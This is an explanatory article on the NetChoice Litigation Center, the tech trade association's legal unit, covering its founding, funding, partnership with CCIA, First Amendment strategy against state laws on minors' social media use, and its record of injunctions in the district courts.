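# The NetChoice Litigation Center: creation, strategy and record

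## What is the NetChoice Litigation Center, and who runs, funds and joins its lawsuits?

The NetChoice Litigation Center is the in-house legal unit of NetChoice, a trade association in Washington, D.C., whose members include Meta, Google and other large online companies. The Center sues governments, mostly US states, to block technology laws, usually before they take effect. It also files amicus briefs, which are arguments that someone outside a case submits to the court. Most of its suits rest on the First Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that bars government from restricting speech.

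NetChoice is much older than the Center. It formed in 2001, according to Issue One's *Big tech spent record sums on lobbying last year* (2025), and its members include Amazon, Snap, X, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet. In Marketplace's *How NetChoice became Big Tech's ally against social media regulation* (2024), the Bloomberg Law reporter Isaiah Poritz described a small group with a libertarian, free-market outlook that had only recently become the industry's "attack dog" in court. He said this was partly because NetChoice filled the gap left by the Internet Association, for years the industry's main voice in Washington, which dissolved after antitrust policy split its members.

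### Launch and staff

NetChoice opened the Center on 21 March 2023 (some accounts wrongly say 2022), giving its litigation work a name and a staff. It already had four federal lawsuits running, which Pluribus News listed in *Tech industry group beefs up efforts to battle states in court*. Three, begun in 2021, challenged a Maryland tax on digital advertising, a Florida law against removing political candidates from platforms, and a Texas law against removing posts for the political views in them. The fourth, begun in December 2022, challenged California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, which requires companies to put young users' interests first when designing services those users are likely to visit.

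Congress had debated tech regulation for years without passing much, and states had begun to write their own rules. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, in *NetChoice launches new litigation center*, described the battle over Silicon Valley regulation as moving from Congress to the courts, where judges were deciding more because there was no comprehensive federal law. Two days after the launch, Pluribus News expected Utah's governor to sign two bills on teenagers' social media accounts that NetChoice had already called unconstitutional. In Maryland, NetChoice was advising lawmakers to drop a children's design bill to "avoid unnecessary litigation".

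The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that the Center was to coordinate the industry's lawsuits and amicus briefs, on antitrust as well as social media. It was also to track local laws, collect legal analysis friendly to tech companies and run programmes for lawyers. NetChoice modelled it on the litigation arm of the US Chamber of Commerce, a large general business lobby.

The first director, Chris Marchese, had worked at the same Chamber unit before joining NetChoice in 2019. NetChoice's launch statement also introduced two colleagues. Nicole Saad Bembridge, the associate director, came from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, where she had co-written twelve amicus briefs for appeals courts. Carl Szabo, NetChoice's vice president and general counsel, had worked for a commissioner at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency. Paul Taske, a former associate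 director, became co-director in 2025 and now runs the Center, according to his NetChoice staff profile, *Paul Taske*. Marchese has moved up to vice president of litigation and legal strategy.

By NetChoice's count, its ongoing lawsuits as plaintiff grew about fourfold, from six in 2023 to 25 by 2026. It reported 19, in 12 states, when it promoted Taske in 2025, and gave the figure of 25 when it announced Marchese's promotion, along with a fourfold rise in amicus briefs. Part of the growth in lawsuits is old suits that have not ended, since a case can stay open through years of appeals. Not every defendant is a state. NetChoice and TechNet, another industry group, sued the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau over its attempt to supervise digital payment companies.

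### How a case moves through the courts

The Center's suits normally begin in a federal district court, before a single judge. NetChoice files a complaint and asks for a preliminary injunction, an order that blocks enforcement while the case continues and that depends largely on who seems likely to win. A permanent injunction comes only with a final judgment. The losing side can appeal either order to a court of appeals, each of which covers a group of states called a circuit, and can meanwhile ask for a stay, which suspends the ruling. If a court stays an injunction, the state can enforce its law even though the district judge found it probably unconstitutional. The appeals court can affirm the ruling, reverse it or vacate it, which means canceling it. The Sixth Circuit vacated a permanent injunction against an Ohio law in June 2026. After vacating a ruling, an appeals court often remands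 the case, sending it back to the district judge for more work. The Supreme Court can review appeals court decisions; it picks most of its cases but also handles emergency requests. The Texas law on political posts, HB 20, went through nearly all of these steps, according to a chronology from CCIA, NetChoice's co-plaintiff. A district judge blocked the law in December 2021. The Fifth Circuit let it take effect in May 2022, and the Supreme Court blocked it again the same month. The Fifth Circuit then ruled for Texas by two votes to one but stayed its own ruling, and in July 2024 the Supreme Court sent the case back to the lower courts.

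### Money and outside lawyers

NetChoice is a nonprofit business league that files a public tax return each year. Its revenue was $2.2 million in 2019, $3.2 million in 2020, $14.6 million in 2021, $34.1 million in 2022 and $15.3 million in 2023, according to *Netchoice*, its entry in ProPublica's database of nonprofit tax returns.

The 2022 peak came before the Center existed, and very little of the money went to lawyers. Siviq, a website that republishes the returns line by line, lists $16.4 million for outside lobbying that year, about half of all spending, and $666,498 for outside legal work. The legal figure exactly matches the fall in NetChoice's total assets during 2022, which may be a coincidence but looks more like a data-entry error. The later returns don't have this problem, and they show a real change in how NetChoice spends.

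| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $34.1m | $15.3m | $22.6m |
| Total spending | $31.6m | $13.2m | $21.5m |
| Outside lobbying fees | $16.4m | $4.5m | $6.4m |
| Outside legal fees | $0.67m | $1.28m | $5.86m |
| Legal fees as share of spending | 2% | 10% | 27% |

In 2020, the year before the Florida and Texas suits, NetChoice's legal expenses were $3,129, according to Siviq. By 2024, the Center's first full calendar year, they were close to its lobbying expenses and more than twice its payroll of $2.7 million for 12 employees, so most of the litigation money goes to outside firms rather than to the Center's staff.

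A few firms receive nearly all of NetChoice's legal fees. According to Siviq, NetChoice paid $889,346 in 2023, about 70% of its legal fees, to Clement & Murphy, the practice of former US solicitor general Paul Clement. Siviq's figures for 2024 are $2.93 million to Lehotsky Keller, $1.46 million to Clement & Murphy and $1.06 million to Davis Wright Tremaine, together 93% of the total. Poritz told Marketplace that the outside firms help NetChoice craft its complaints and explain clearly how a law would harm speech online.

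The lobbying line is broader than its name suggests. Its largest recipient in 2024 was Plus Communications, which received $3.8 million. A year earlier, NetChoice had labelled the same firm's work "contracted services". Issue One counted only $677,500 of federal lobbying by NetChoice in 2024, so most of the $6.4 million presumably went to state lobbying or public campaigns.

These returns do not show who pays for the lawsuits. Of the $22.2 million that NetChoice received in contributions in 2024, it classed $2.8 million as membership dues. The return does not name the sources of the other $19.4 million, because NetChoice did not have to file a schedule of donors. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette described the group as funded by Alphabet and Meta, which nobody seems to dispute, but outsiders cannot work out from the filings how much either company gave. The filings also do not match law firms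 to cases or give the cost of any one suit, and they would not show payments that a member company made directly to a law firm. No independent accountant had audited the accounts behind the 2023 and 2024 returns.

### CCIA and the division of suits

One contributor, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), is known because it reported its payment. It gave NetChoice $518,750 in 2022 "To Support Cooperative Efforts on Platform Litigation", according to Cause IQ, a database of nonprofit finances.

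CCIA is an older and broader trade group, founded in 1972, with staff in Europe as well as Washington. Stephanie Joyce heads its own litigation centre, and CCIA says its court work has expanded significantly since 2021 as states moved to regulate social media. It is close to NetChoice in size. Siviq's *Computer and Communications Industry* puts its 2024 revenue at $24.0 million and its legal fees at $2.5 million. The two groups share lawyers. CCIA paid Lehotsky Keller $500,000 and Clement & Murphy $376,024 that year.

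NetChoice and CCIA have sued together four times over state laws on social media and children online. NetChoice's other notable joint suit, filed with the US Chamber of Commerce and several other business groups, challenged Maryland's advertising tax. CCIA has also sued without NetChoice over app store accountability acts, a newer type of law that requires app stores to check users' ages and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads anything.

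| Law | What it does | Plaintiffs |
|---|---|---|
| Florida SB 7072 | Fines platforms that remove political candidates | NetChoice, CCIA |
| Texas HB 20 | Bars platforms from removing posts for their political views | NetChoice, CCIA |
| Texas HB 18 | Sets duties towards children online, with tools for parents | NetChoice, CCIA |
| Florida HB 3 | Bars under-14s from social media accounts; 14- and 15-year-olds need a parent's consent | NetChoice, CCIA |
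| Maryland advertising tax | Taxes digital advertising | NetChoice, US Chamber of Commerce, other business groups |
| Texas SB 2420 | Age checks and parental consent in app stores | CCIA |
| Utah app-store law | Age checks and parental consent in app stores | CCIA |

*Children's Online Privacy in 2026* (2026), by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, follows both of CCIA's app-store suits up to June 2026. In Texas, CCIA won a preliminary injunction before the law was due to take effect on 1 January 2026. The Fifth Circuit stayed the injunction on 28 May, and emergency petitions to lift the stay were then filed with the Supreme Court. In Utah, while the two sides were still filing their arguments, the legislature removed the state's power to enforce the law and left enforcement to private lawsuits. With no state enforcement left to block, the parties agreed to drop the case without a ruling, and most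 of the law is now due to take effect in May 2027.

NetChoice has brought most of its recent cases without CCIA. Loeb & Loeb's survey covers NetChoice challenges to children's design codes in California and South Carolina, and to limits on minors' social media use in Arkansas, California, Colorado, Georgia, Louisiana, Mississippi, Nebraska, Ohio, Tennessee, Utah and Virginia.

It is unclear why the two groups divide the work this way, and neither appears to have explained it publicly. Biometric Update, a trade news site, offers a partial explanation for the app-store cases in *Online safety laws in US face powerful pushback* (2025). Apple belongs to CCIA but not to NetChoice, and its chief executive, Tim Cook, personally lobbied the governor against the Texas law. That would help explain why CCIA sued, but not why NetChoice stayed out, since Google, which runs the other major app store, belongs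 to both groups.

Although the two groups have filed separate lawsuits, they still write amicus briefs together, including one supporting Apple's request to stay an injunction and one supporting Google in a suit by the Republican National Committee. Both briefs appear on NetChoice's website.

### The "front group" charge

Critics accuse the member companies of using NetChoice to fight laws they would rather not be seen fighting. The advocacy group Accountable Tech calls NetChoice a "front group" and contrasts the companies' public statements with its lawsuits. Google, for example, praised "age-appropriate design principles" in October 2023, ten months after NetChoice had sued to block California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act. Meta advertises its tools for parents while NetChoice sues over parental-consent laws in Arkansas and Utah.

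The contrast is real, though a company can agree with a principle and still think a particular statute is badly written. Other parts of Accountable Tech's criticism are careless. It names Apple among the companies working through NetChoice, which conflicts with Biometric Update's report that Apple is not a member. It also accuses Snap and X of funding lawsuits to overturn the Kids Online Safety Act, but the act was then only a bill in Congress, so no one could sue over it. As evidence, it quotes a NetChoice comment that rulings against state laws exposed legal problems in the bill.

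Poritz, a reporter rather than a campaigner, makes a milder version of the charge. Poritz told Marketplace that NetChoice is unusually willing to be loud in public, and that this "gives cover" to companies reluctant to speak for themselves on subjects such as child safety.

In its launch statement, NetChoice describes itself as protecting "the constitutional rights of all Americans", and it has sued both Republican and Democratic states. Szabo told Poritz that litigation is a last resort when lobbying fails. He argued that state legislatures often sit for only a few months and can turn a bill into law within a week, which leaves little time to stop it before it passes.

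NetChoice's formal structure supports its critics less than they might expect. On its 2024 return, in Siviq's copy, NetChoice reported that it had no members with the power to elect its board or approve its decisions, whereas CCIA's member companies elect CCIA's board. But contributions and dues made up 98% of NetChoice's revenue that year, so it has good reason to keep its contributors happy.

Critics also object to NetChoice passing some of that money to other organisations. Issue One, which campaigns for nonprofits to disclose tech-industry funding, reported in *New tax documents detail how Big Tech underwrites advocacy efforts* that NetChoice gave $580,000 in 2024 to Patriot Voices, a conservative group opposed to the Kids Online Safety Act. That was more than three quarters of what the group raised. NetChoice also supplied all of the $210,000 that the Stop Child Predators Coalition raised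 in 2023.

However, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), all civil-liberties groups, have also backed NetChoice in court with amicus briefs. They have no obvious stake in Meta's profits and worry instead about what a government could do with the power to decide which speech a website carries or who may read it. FIRE has small ties to NetChoice. Marchese once worked at FIRE as a communications assistant, and NetChoice's 2023 tax return, in Siviq's copy, lists a $10,000 grant to FIRE, one of the four smallest of 28 grants totaling $1.3 million. Neither the ACLU nor EFF appears among NetChoice's grant recipients for 2022, 2023 or 2024.

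## How does the strategy of suing before enforcement work, and where is it weak?

The Litigation Center typically brings suits that are both pre-enforcement challenges, filed before the state has used the law against anyone, and facial challenges, which ask the court to strike down the whole law. A narrower as-applied challenge contests a law only as it affects a particular company or activity. A company can also bring an as-applied challenge before enforcement, so it can sue early without challenging the whole law.

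The strategy worked about as well as it can against Arkansas's Act 689, the Social Media Safety Act of 2023. The act required certain social media companies to use an outside vendor to check the age of every Arkansas account holder, and to refuse accounts to minors without a parent's consent. Companies that failed to check ages risked criminal charges, civil penalties and private lawsuits.

### Filing and standing

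Arkansas's governor signed the social media age-verification act in April 2023, and it was due to take effect on 1 September. According to NetChoice's timeline of the case, it sued on 29 June and asked for a preliminary injunction on 7 July. In *Why We're Suing to Enjoin Arkansas's Social Media Age-Verification Law*, its policy counsel, Paul Taske (2023), called the act a roadblock for adults as well as children, since adults who refused to show identification would lose access too. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Griffin* (2023), Judge Timothy Brooks of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Arkansas heard evidence on 15 August and blocked the act on 31 August. Arkansas had less than six weeks between the injunction request and the hearing to assemble its experts and exhibits.

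A plaintiff must have standing, which normally means showing that the law will injure it. NetChoice does not run a social network, so it relied on associational standing, which lets a group sue for its members if they could have sued themselves, the case fits the group's purpose, and the members do not each need to take part. The injury it claimed was the cost of compliance. A Nextdoor engineering manager stated that meeting the Arkansas act's requirements would take at least six months and raise costs by up to 3,000%. Arkansas disputed the size of the burden but did not dispute that there would be one.

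NetChoice also claimed that the act violated the free-speech rights of people who use its members' sites, and Arkansas fought this claim much harder. It argued that profit-seeking companies cannot speak for parents and children because they do not share their concerns. Brooks compared the companies to shopkeepers. The Supreme Court let a beer seller assert the rights of young male customers in 1976 and booksellers assert the rights of book buyers in 1988.

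Not every court accepts the comparison. The Sixth Circuit ruled in June 2026 that NetChoice was not the right party to assert the rights of children who use social media, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Revives Ohio's Social Media Limits for Minors* (2026). This is a serious problem for NetChoice because its best arguments against age checks are about users. The law professor Eric Goldman points out in *Arkansas' Social Media Safety Act Permanently Enjoined* that Brooks's final ruling dealt with the act's effects on users and did not address whether the platforms were themselves engaged in expression.

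### The claims against Act 689

The outcome of a First Amendment case often depends on which test the judge applies. Under strict scrutiny, the state must prove that its law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, and few laws pass. Intermediate scrutiny requires only a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing speech and a law that does not burden much more speech than necessary. Strict scrutiny generally applies when a law is content-based, meaning that it singles out speech for its subject or message.

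NetChoice therefore looks closely at how a law defines the companies it covers. Act 689 covered sites that people use primarily for "interacting socially", but exempted services devoted to gaming or career development, and sites whose operators choose the news, sports or entertainment themselves. NetChoice argued that nobody could tell whether the act covered a site without looking at its content. Arkansas replied that it was regulating a place, as it would a bar. The state's expert, Tony Allen, had compared Facebook to a shopping mall with different stores. When Brooks asked why Arkansas was checking ages at the mall's front door, the state's lawyer answered that "the whole mall is a bar".

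In 2023 Brooks leaned towards strict scrutiny but applied the intermediate test, and found that the act would probably fail even that. Brooks settled on strict scrutiny in the final ruling, *NetChoice, LLC v. Griffin* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Arkansas, 2025). Arkansas had strengthened the case for strict scrutiny by writing in a brief that the act regulated subject matter, which is close to the definition of a content-based law. Brooks also found that the act favored some speakers over others, since it left film studios and established news outlets alone but burdened "the TikTok chef, and the citizen journalist".

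The act then failed on its details. Arkansas said it had used a national count of reports of suspected child exploitation to target the most dangerous platforms. The act covered Facebook and Instagram, which had the most reports, but exempted Google, WhatsApp, Omegle and Snapchat, which came third to sixth. Arkansas also insisted that the act covered Nextdoor, which had one report all year. As Brooks acknowledged, the count did not adjust for the number of users, so it was poor evidence that a platform was either dangerous or safe. Once a parent had consented, the act did not limit what a child saw or how long the child stayed online. Without consent, it kept children away from everything on a covered site, including harmless material, although parents already had controls on phones, routers, browsers and the platforms themselves.

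Brooks did not doubt that social media can harm minors, and NetChoice did not dispute the risks. Both sides also agreed that adults and minors use these sites for speech that the First Amendment protects, so NetChoice had much less to prove.

NetChoice usually adds claims that do not depend on the level of scrutiny. One is that the law is too vague for people to tell what it requires of them. Act 689 did not say whether the user's or the company's "primary purpose" counted. Arkansas's lawyer told the court that the act did not cover Snapchat, while the state's expert and one of the act's sponsors said that it did. Brooks found the act too vague to enforce. The vagueness claim belongs to the companies, so it can survive even if a court refuses to let NetChoice assert users' rights. It can still fail, however, and the Sixth Circuit rejected the vagueness claim against Ohio's law as well.

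Another common claim is preemption, the argument that federal law overrides a conflicting state law. Bloomberg Law's *Tech Group Sues Arkansas Over Teen Social Media Restrictions* (2023) reported that the Act 689 complaint included a preemption claim. NetChoice also argued that Arkansas was regulating the internet outside its borders. Brooks struck down the act without deciding either point, because NetChoice had asked for final judgment only on its speech and vagueness claims.

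Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act, which bars treating online services as the publisher of what others post, matters more when a state creates new liability for content. Arkansas created such liability in Act 901 of 2025, which lets parents sue if content on a platform is linked to a child's eating disorder or suicide. NetChoice argued that Act 901 conflicts with the Communications Decency Act, according to KTLO's *Judge temporarily blocks Arkansas Social Media Liability Law* (2025). If a parent's claim would hold a platform responsible for another user's post, NetChoice could win under Section 230 without arguing about scrutiny.

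### From preliminary to permanent injunction

To win a preliminary injunction, NetChoice had to address four questions: whether it was likely to win the case, whether its members or their users would otherwise suffer harm that no later remedy could repair, whether that harm outweighed the harm to the state, and whether an injunction served the public interest. In a speech case, the answer to the first question usually decides the rest, because courts treat even a brief loss of First Amendment rights as irreparable harm and assume that the public benefits when a state obeys the Constitution. This is a large part of why NetChoice prefers First Amendment claims to others.

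NetChoice then sought a quick permanent injunction through summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, arguing that the act's problems were "so glaring" that the court needed no more facts, according to Tech Policy Press's case tracker. Brooks first allowed a limited exchange of evidence, then on 31 March 2025 declared the act unconstitutional and barred Arkansas from enforcing it against anyone, not just NetChoice's members.

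Arkansas appealed to the Eighth Circuit on 30 April. It later asked to have the appeal dismissed and the injunction vacated, which NetChoice opposed. The two sides then filed their main arguments between December 2025 and February 2026. The act has never taken effect, so NetChoice's members have benefited from two and a half years of delay, whatever the Eighth Circuit decides.

### *Moody v. NetChoice*

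The main legal obstacle to this strategy comes from one of NetChoice's own cases, *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided on 1 July 2024. The case concerned the Florida and Texas laws on how platforms moderate posts. The Eleventh Circuit had kept most of Florida's law blocked, while the Fifth Circuit had sided with Texas, reasoning that content moderation is not speech. The Supreme Court unanimously vacated both rulings, but only six justices joined any part of Justice Elena Kagan's opinion for the Court, and only five joined all of it.

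On content moderation, Kagan largely agreed with NetChoice. A newspaper editor engages in expression by choosing among other people's articles, and so do parade organizers by choosing which groups may march. Kagan put Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage in the same category because the companies remove, rank and label posts under their own published standards. It did not matter that they accept nearly everything, since the parade organizers had been lenient too. Texas wanted a better balance of viewpoints on the platforms, but Kagan wrote that a state may not alter private speech for that purpose. The Texas law would probably fail even intermediate scrutiny as applied to those feeds.

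In past cases, the Court had let California require a shopping mall to admit people handing out leaflets and let Congress require law schools to admit military recruiters, because neither the mall nor the schools were expressing anything by hosting them. Some online services may be more like the mall. Kagan suggested that delivering direct messages may involve less editorial choice than running a feed, and left open how the laws affected Gmail's filters, customer reviews on Etsy, payments on Venmo or rides on Uber.

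The Court vacated both rulings because NetChoice had challenged the laws as a whole, but the arguments had focused on a few famous feeds. Outside the First Amendment, a facial challenge normally fails if the law has any valid application. The standard is easier to meet in speech cases, but the challenger must still show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. A court therefore has to work out everything the law covers, decide which applications are unconstitutional, and compare them with the rest.

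Suppose a state bans online services from hiding messages because of their viewpoint, and the ban covers four social networks, three email providers, two payment apps and a ride-hailing app. A court might find the ban unconstitutional for the four networks, which curate their feeds, and valid for the other six services, which mostly pass messages along. If the court counts services, the valid applications outnumber the unconstitutional ones six to four. But if the four feeds carry 95% of the messages affected, the ban looks mainly like a rule about feeds, and NetChoice should probably win. Courts have set no numerical threshold, and *Moody* does not say whether to count companies, features, users or posts. Kagan allowed that the main feeds might deserve more weight if they were the main things regulated.

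In an as-applied case, one of the four networks could challenge the ban only as it applies to its own feed, and the judge could ignore email. Justice Amy Coney Barrett recommended this route in a concurring opinion. She thought a facial challenge to either state's law probably required a court "to bite off more than it can chew".

Nine months after *Moody*, Arkansas tried to use the decision against NetChoice and failed. Brooks reasoned that Act 689 imposed the same obstacle on users of every site it covered, so studying each site separately would add little. Arkansas had also named no plainly legitimate application of the act and had not said what further evidence it wanted. This was hardly the full comparison described in *Moody*, where Kagan put the burden on NetChoice. But age checks for entering a site are much easier to judge as a whole than moderation rules, whose effects vary from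 one feature to the next.

### Age checks after *Free Speech Coalition*

Three months after the Act 689 ruling, the Supreme Court gave states a better argument. On 27 June 2025, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, it upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to verify users' ages, as Bloomberg Law's *NetChoice Sues Arkansas for Restrictive Social Media Laws* (2025) reported. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny, reasoning that states may keep sexual material from minors when it is obscene for them, and that checking ages burdens adults only incidentally. States can now argue that an age check does not automatically trigger strict scrutiny, even when adults must show identification to reach speech they have a right to see. The decision also weakens the part of Brooks's reasoning that relied on older decisions treating such checks as a heavy burden on adults.

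NetChoice answers that social media is different because most of its content is lawful for minors too. CCIA and NetChoice's *Brief for Plaintiffs-Appellees* (2025), filed that September in the appeal over Florida's HB 3, compares the law to banning library cards for all children because some spend too long reading. Florida argued that the law regulated conduct, namely creating accounts, and protected children from addiction. The two groups replied that people open accounts to speak and listen, and that a state cannot restrict speech because people find it compelling.

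The distinction seems sound, because Texas was restricting access to material that it could lawfully keep from children, whereas Arkansas had agreed that minors use social media for protected speech. It is weaker against a state that can show it is targeting a feature, such as endless scrolling, rather than the posts themselves. As a fallback, NetChoice and CCIA argue that HB 3 also fails intermediate scrutiny, which is easier for the state to meet. Brooks's 2023 ruling gives that argument some support, since Act 689 did badly under the same test.

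### Do these suits ask for too much?

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, thinks NetChoice has been asking courts for immunity from regulation without doing the work needed to justify it. Its senior counsel, Megan Iorio, wrote in *Far From a Punt, SCOTUS's NetChoice Decision Crushes Big Tech's Big Litigation* (2024) that the industry seeks the broadest possible relief "based on nothing more than vibes". EPIC had filed briefs on California's side, so it is not neutral, but its main example is good.

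California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act imposes many different duties, covering default privacy settings, data collection, risk assessments and more. According to Iorio, NetChoice said the act applied to most companies online, listed ten categories, and then analyzed the act as though it affected them all in the same way. Iorio also says NetChoice treated features such as autoplay as expressive without explaining why. NetChoice then argued that the act's complexity would leave companies unsure of their duties and lead them to restrict speech as a precaution. Iorio's deeper objection is that a facial challenge to a new law requires a judge to interpret all of it at once, rather than over many cases with real facts, as judges normally do. The judge may then accept the simple reading that NetChoice offers.

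The usual reply is that waiting for enforcement would itself suppress speech. A company facing criminal penalties is unlikely to break a law just to test it. Nextdoor said Arkansas might not be a viable market if the company had to verify ages through an outside vendor. Users are in a worse position, because someone who forgoes an account to avoid uploading a driver's license will never be a defendant who can raise the issue. The Supreme Court made facial challenges easier in speech cases partly for this reason.

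This is a good argument for suing early, but it does not show that NetChoice needs to challenge whole laws. Meta could ask for an injunction covering Instagram before a law takes effect, and the judge would have facts about Instagram to work with. That injunction would be narrower, so other companies would need their own cases, and each might have to hand over internal evidence about its products. As-applied claims are also awkward for a trade association, because the more a case depends on how each member's product works, the harder it is to argue that the members do not need to take part.

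Iorio's prediction that broad suits with thin evidence would not survive *Moody* looks too strong so far, at least in the district courts. In December 2025 Brooks applied the *Moody* test and still blocked Act 901 on a facial claim, according to Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025). EPIC's criticism fits some laws better than others. Iorio contrasted California's code with Arkansas-style age verification, which imposes one main burden and is easier to assess without a long factual record.

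NetChoice has changed its evidence more than its claims. It already had statements from Meta, Snapchat and Nextdoor in the Act 689 case, but its evidence in the Florida moderation case was more detailed. After *Moody*, NetChoice and CCIA amended their Florida complaint and submitted evidence on six named platforms, according to Techdirt's *Judge Says Florida's Social Media Law Is "Literally Impossible" To Obey* (2026). The judge still denied both sides summary judgment, five years after first blocking the law. Proving a case platform by platform is slow, which weakens a strategy that relies on speed.

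NetChoice shows less sign of wanting narrower relief. The Act 689 injunction protects every company, member or not. On the same day as *Free Speech Coalition*, the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. CASA* that federal courts probably lack the power to issue injunctions broader than the plaintiffs need. States can cite that ruling to argue for orders that cover only NetChoice's members. Florida has contested the scope of the HB 3 injunction, and CCIA and NetChoice have defended it. Member-only orders would still protect Meta and Google, so the main losers would be companies outside the association.

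### Algorithms and AI

*Moody* protects feeds that reflect a company's own standards, but Kagan expressly did not decide what happens when an algorithm responds only to a user's behavior. Barrett thought the First Amendment protects people's choice to remove certain posts even if an algorithm they write to find those posts does nearly all the deleting. She was less sure about an algorithm that just shows people more of what they already like. She also asked about a company that tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and lets a large language model decide what that means, since it might then be hard to say that a person chose which ideas to exclude.

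The question matters to NetChoice because several states now regulate personalized feeds. In the Florida case, the state argued that algorithms make the decisions without human involvement. Judge Robert Hinkle disagreed. In a passage that Techdirt quotes, he reasoned that people had written the standards the algorithms applied, and that the First Amendment still covers a feed that mixes human judgment with algorithms or AI. His reasoning helps the large social networks, which all have such standards, but it doesn't settle whether the First Amendment covers a feed that has no editorial standards or one whose standards come from a model instead of people.

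NetChoice's lawsuits have raised AI-related issues mainly by challenging these rules on feeds and algorithms. Its review of 2025 (NetChoice, 2025) covers ten new cases and mentions a challenge to Arkansas's limits on personalized feeds, but none to a statute specifically about AI.

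## How often has NetChoice won in the district courts?

NetChoice has won most of the injunctions it has sought in the district courts, although some cover only part of a law. Clark (2024), in *NetChoice’s Leadership of Tech’s Legal Fights with States*, counted ten lawsuits by September 2024 and temporary injunctions in nine of them. Clark did not name the exception, but it was probably the challenge to Maryland's advertising tax, where NetChoice did not win an injunction until October 2025.

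The table below has one row per law rather than per lawsuit, because one suit can challenge two laws and one law can produce several injunctions. It shows how the district court ruled, regardless of what happened on appeal. If the court issued a permanent injunction, the table lists that instead of any earlier preliminary one.

| Law | Federal district court | Date | District result |
|---|---|---|---|
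| Arkansas Act 689 | Western Arkansas | 31 March 2025 | Permanent injunction |
| Ohio parental notification act | Southern Ohio | 16 April 2025 | Permanent injunction |
| Maryland advertising tax: ban on telling customers about it (with CCIA) | Maryland | October 2025 | Permanent injunction |
| Louisiana Act 456 | Middle Louisiana | 15 December 2025 | Permanent injunction |
| Florida SB 7072 (with CCIA) | Northern Florida | June 2021 | Preliminary injunction |
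| Texas HB 20 (with CCIA) | Western Texas | December 2021 | Preliminary injunction |
| Utah Minor Protection in Social Media Act | Utah | 10 September 2024 | Preliminary injunction |
| Mississippi HB 1126 | Southern Mississippi | 2024, again in 2025 | Preliminary injunction |
| California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act | Northern California | 2023, again in 2025 | Preliminary injunction |
| Florida HB 3 (with CCIA) | Northern Florida | 2025 | Preliminary injunction |
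| Georgia SB 351 | Northern Georgia | 2025 | Preliminary injunction |
| California online marketplace law | California | 2025 | Preliminary injunction |
| Colorado HB 24-1136 | Colorado | 6 November 2025 | Preliminary injunction |
| Arkansas Act 901 | Western Arkansas | 15 December 2025 | Preliminary injunction |
| Virginia SB 854 | Eastern Virginia | 27 February 2026 | Preliminary injunction |
| Arkansas Act 900 | Western Arkansas | 20 April 2026 | Preliminary injunction |
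| Texas HB 18 (with CCIA) | Western Texas | 2024 | Partial preliminary injunction |
| California SB 976 | Northern California | December 2024 | Partial preliminary injunction |
| Nebraska Parental Rights in Social Media Act | Nebraska | June 2026 | Partial preliminary injunction |
| Tennessee social media law | Middle Tennessee | 2025 | Preliminary injunction denied |

Tennessee's law is the only one in the table that a district judge did not block even in part, and an appeals court revived NetChoice's challenge to it in August 2026, according to MediaPost's *Tech Group Can Seek To Block Tennessee Social Media Law, Court Says* (2026). An exact win rate is not available because the district court results are unconfirmed for three other state laws that NetChoice has challenged: Georgia's online marketplace act, Minnesota's SF 4097 and California's warning-label law.

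NetChoice has also challenged seven laws without a reported ruling on an injunction.

| Law | Suit filed | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland Kids Code | 3 February 2025 | Judge allowed a second amended complaint, July 2026 |
| South Carolina design code | 9 February 2026 | NetChoice requested an injunction, 9 March 2026 |
| Chicago social media tax | 13 March 2026 | Complaint filed |
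| Minnesota warning-label law | 29 April 2026 | Both sides still arguing, July 2026 |
| Illinois social media fee | Between June and October 2026 | Complaint filed |
| Illinois digital advertising tax | Between June and October 2026 | Complaint filed |
| New York S4505 (warning labels) | 13 November 2026 | Complaint filed |

### Age checks and parental consent

Louisiana's Act 456 (SB 162) required age checks and a parent's consent for minors' accounts. It also restricted advertising and messages to minors. NetChoice sued in March 2025, and in September both sides asked for final judgment. Judge John deGravelles sided with NetChoice on 15 December in *NetChoice v. Murrill* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Louisiana, 2025). He relied on a 2011 Supreme Court ruling that states have no "free-floating power to restrict the ideas to which children may be exposed".

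This was NetChoice's first permanent injunction against limits on advertising to minors. By NetChoice's account, the court found that the limits interfered with websites' choices about what to publish, and that Louisiana could not identify any social media ad that would have harmed a minor. The messaging rule failed because it burdened harmless and useful conversations along with dangerous ones.

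NetChoice won even though, according to Law360's *NetChoice v. Murrill et al*, it dropped an expert witness in August 2025 after Louisiana's attorney general alleged that the expert's declaration contained "AI-fabricated quotations and citations". NetChoice acknowledged that the expert's report was "misattributed".

The injunction against Arkansas's Act 689 protects every company, but the Louisiana injunction covers only ten NetChoice members. MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Louisiana Social Media Parental Consent Law* lists them as Meta, Nextdoor, Pinterest, Reddit, Snapchat, X, YouTube, Tumblr, Discord and Twitch. MediaPost's *Mississippi Can't Enforce Social Media Law Against Meta, YouTube And Others* reported that the later Mississippi injunction covers only eight members and left the state free to sue TikTok. Both orders still protect most of the largest platforms. Louisiana has appealed,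 and the two sides filed their main briefs in March and May 2026.

Utah's Minor Protection in Social Media Act of 2024 replaced two 2023 laws that opponents had challenged as unconstitutional, and state officials expected the new version to survive, according to Fortune (2024). The act required platforms to check ages, apply privacy settings to minors' accounts and limit some features on them. Judge Robert Shelby blocked it three weeks before it was due to take effect.

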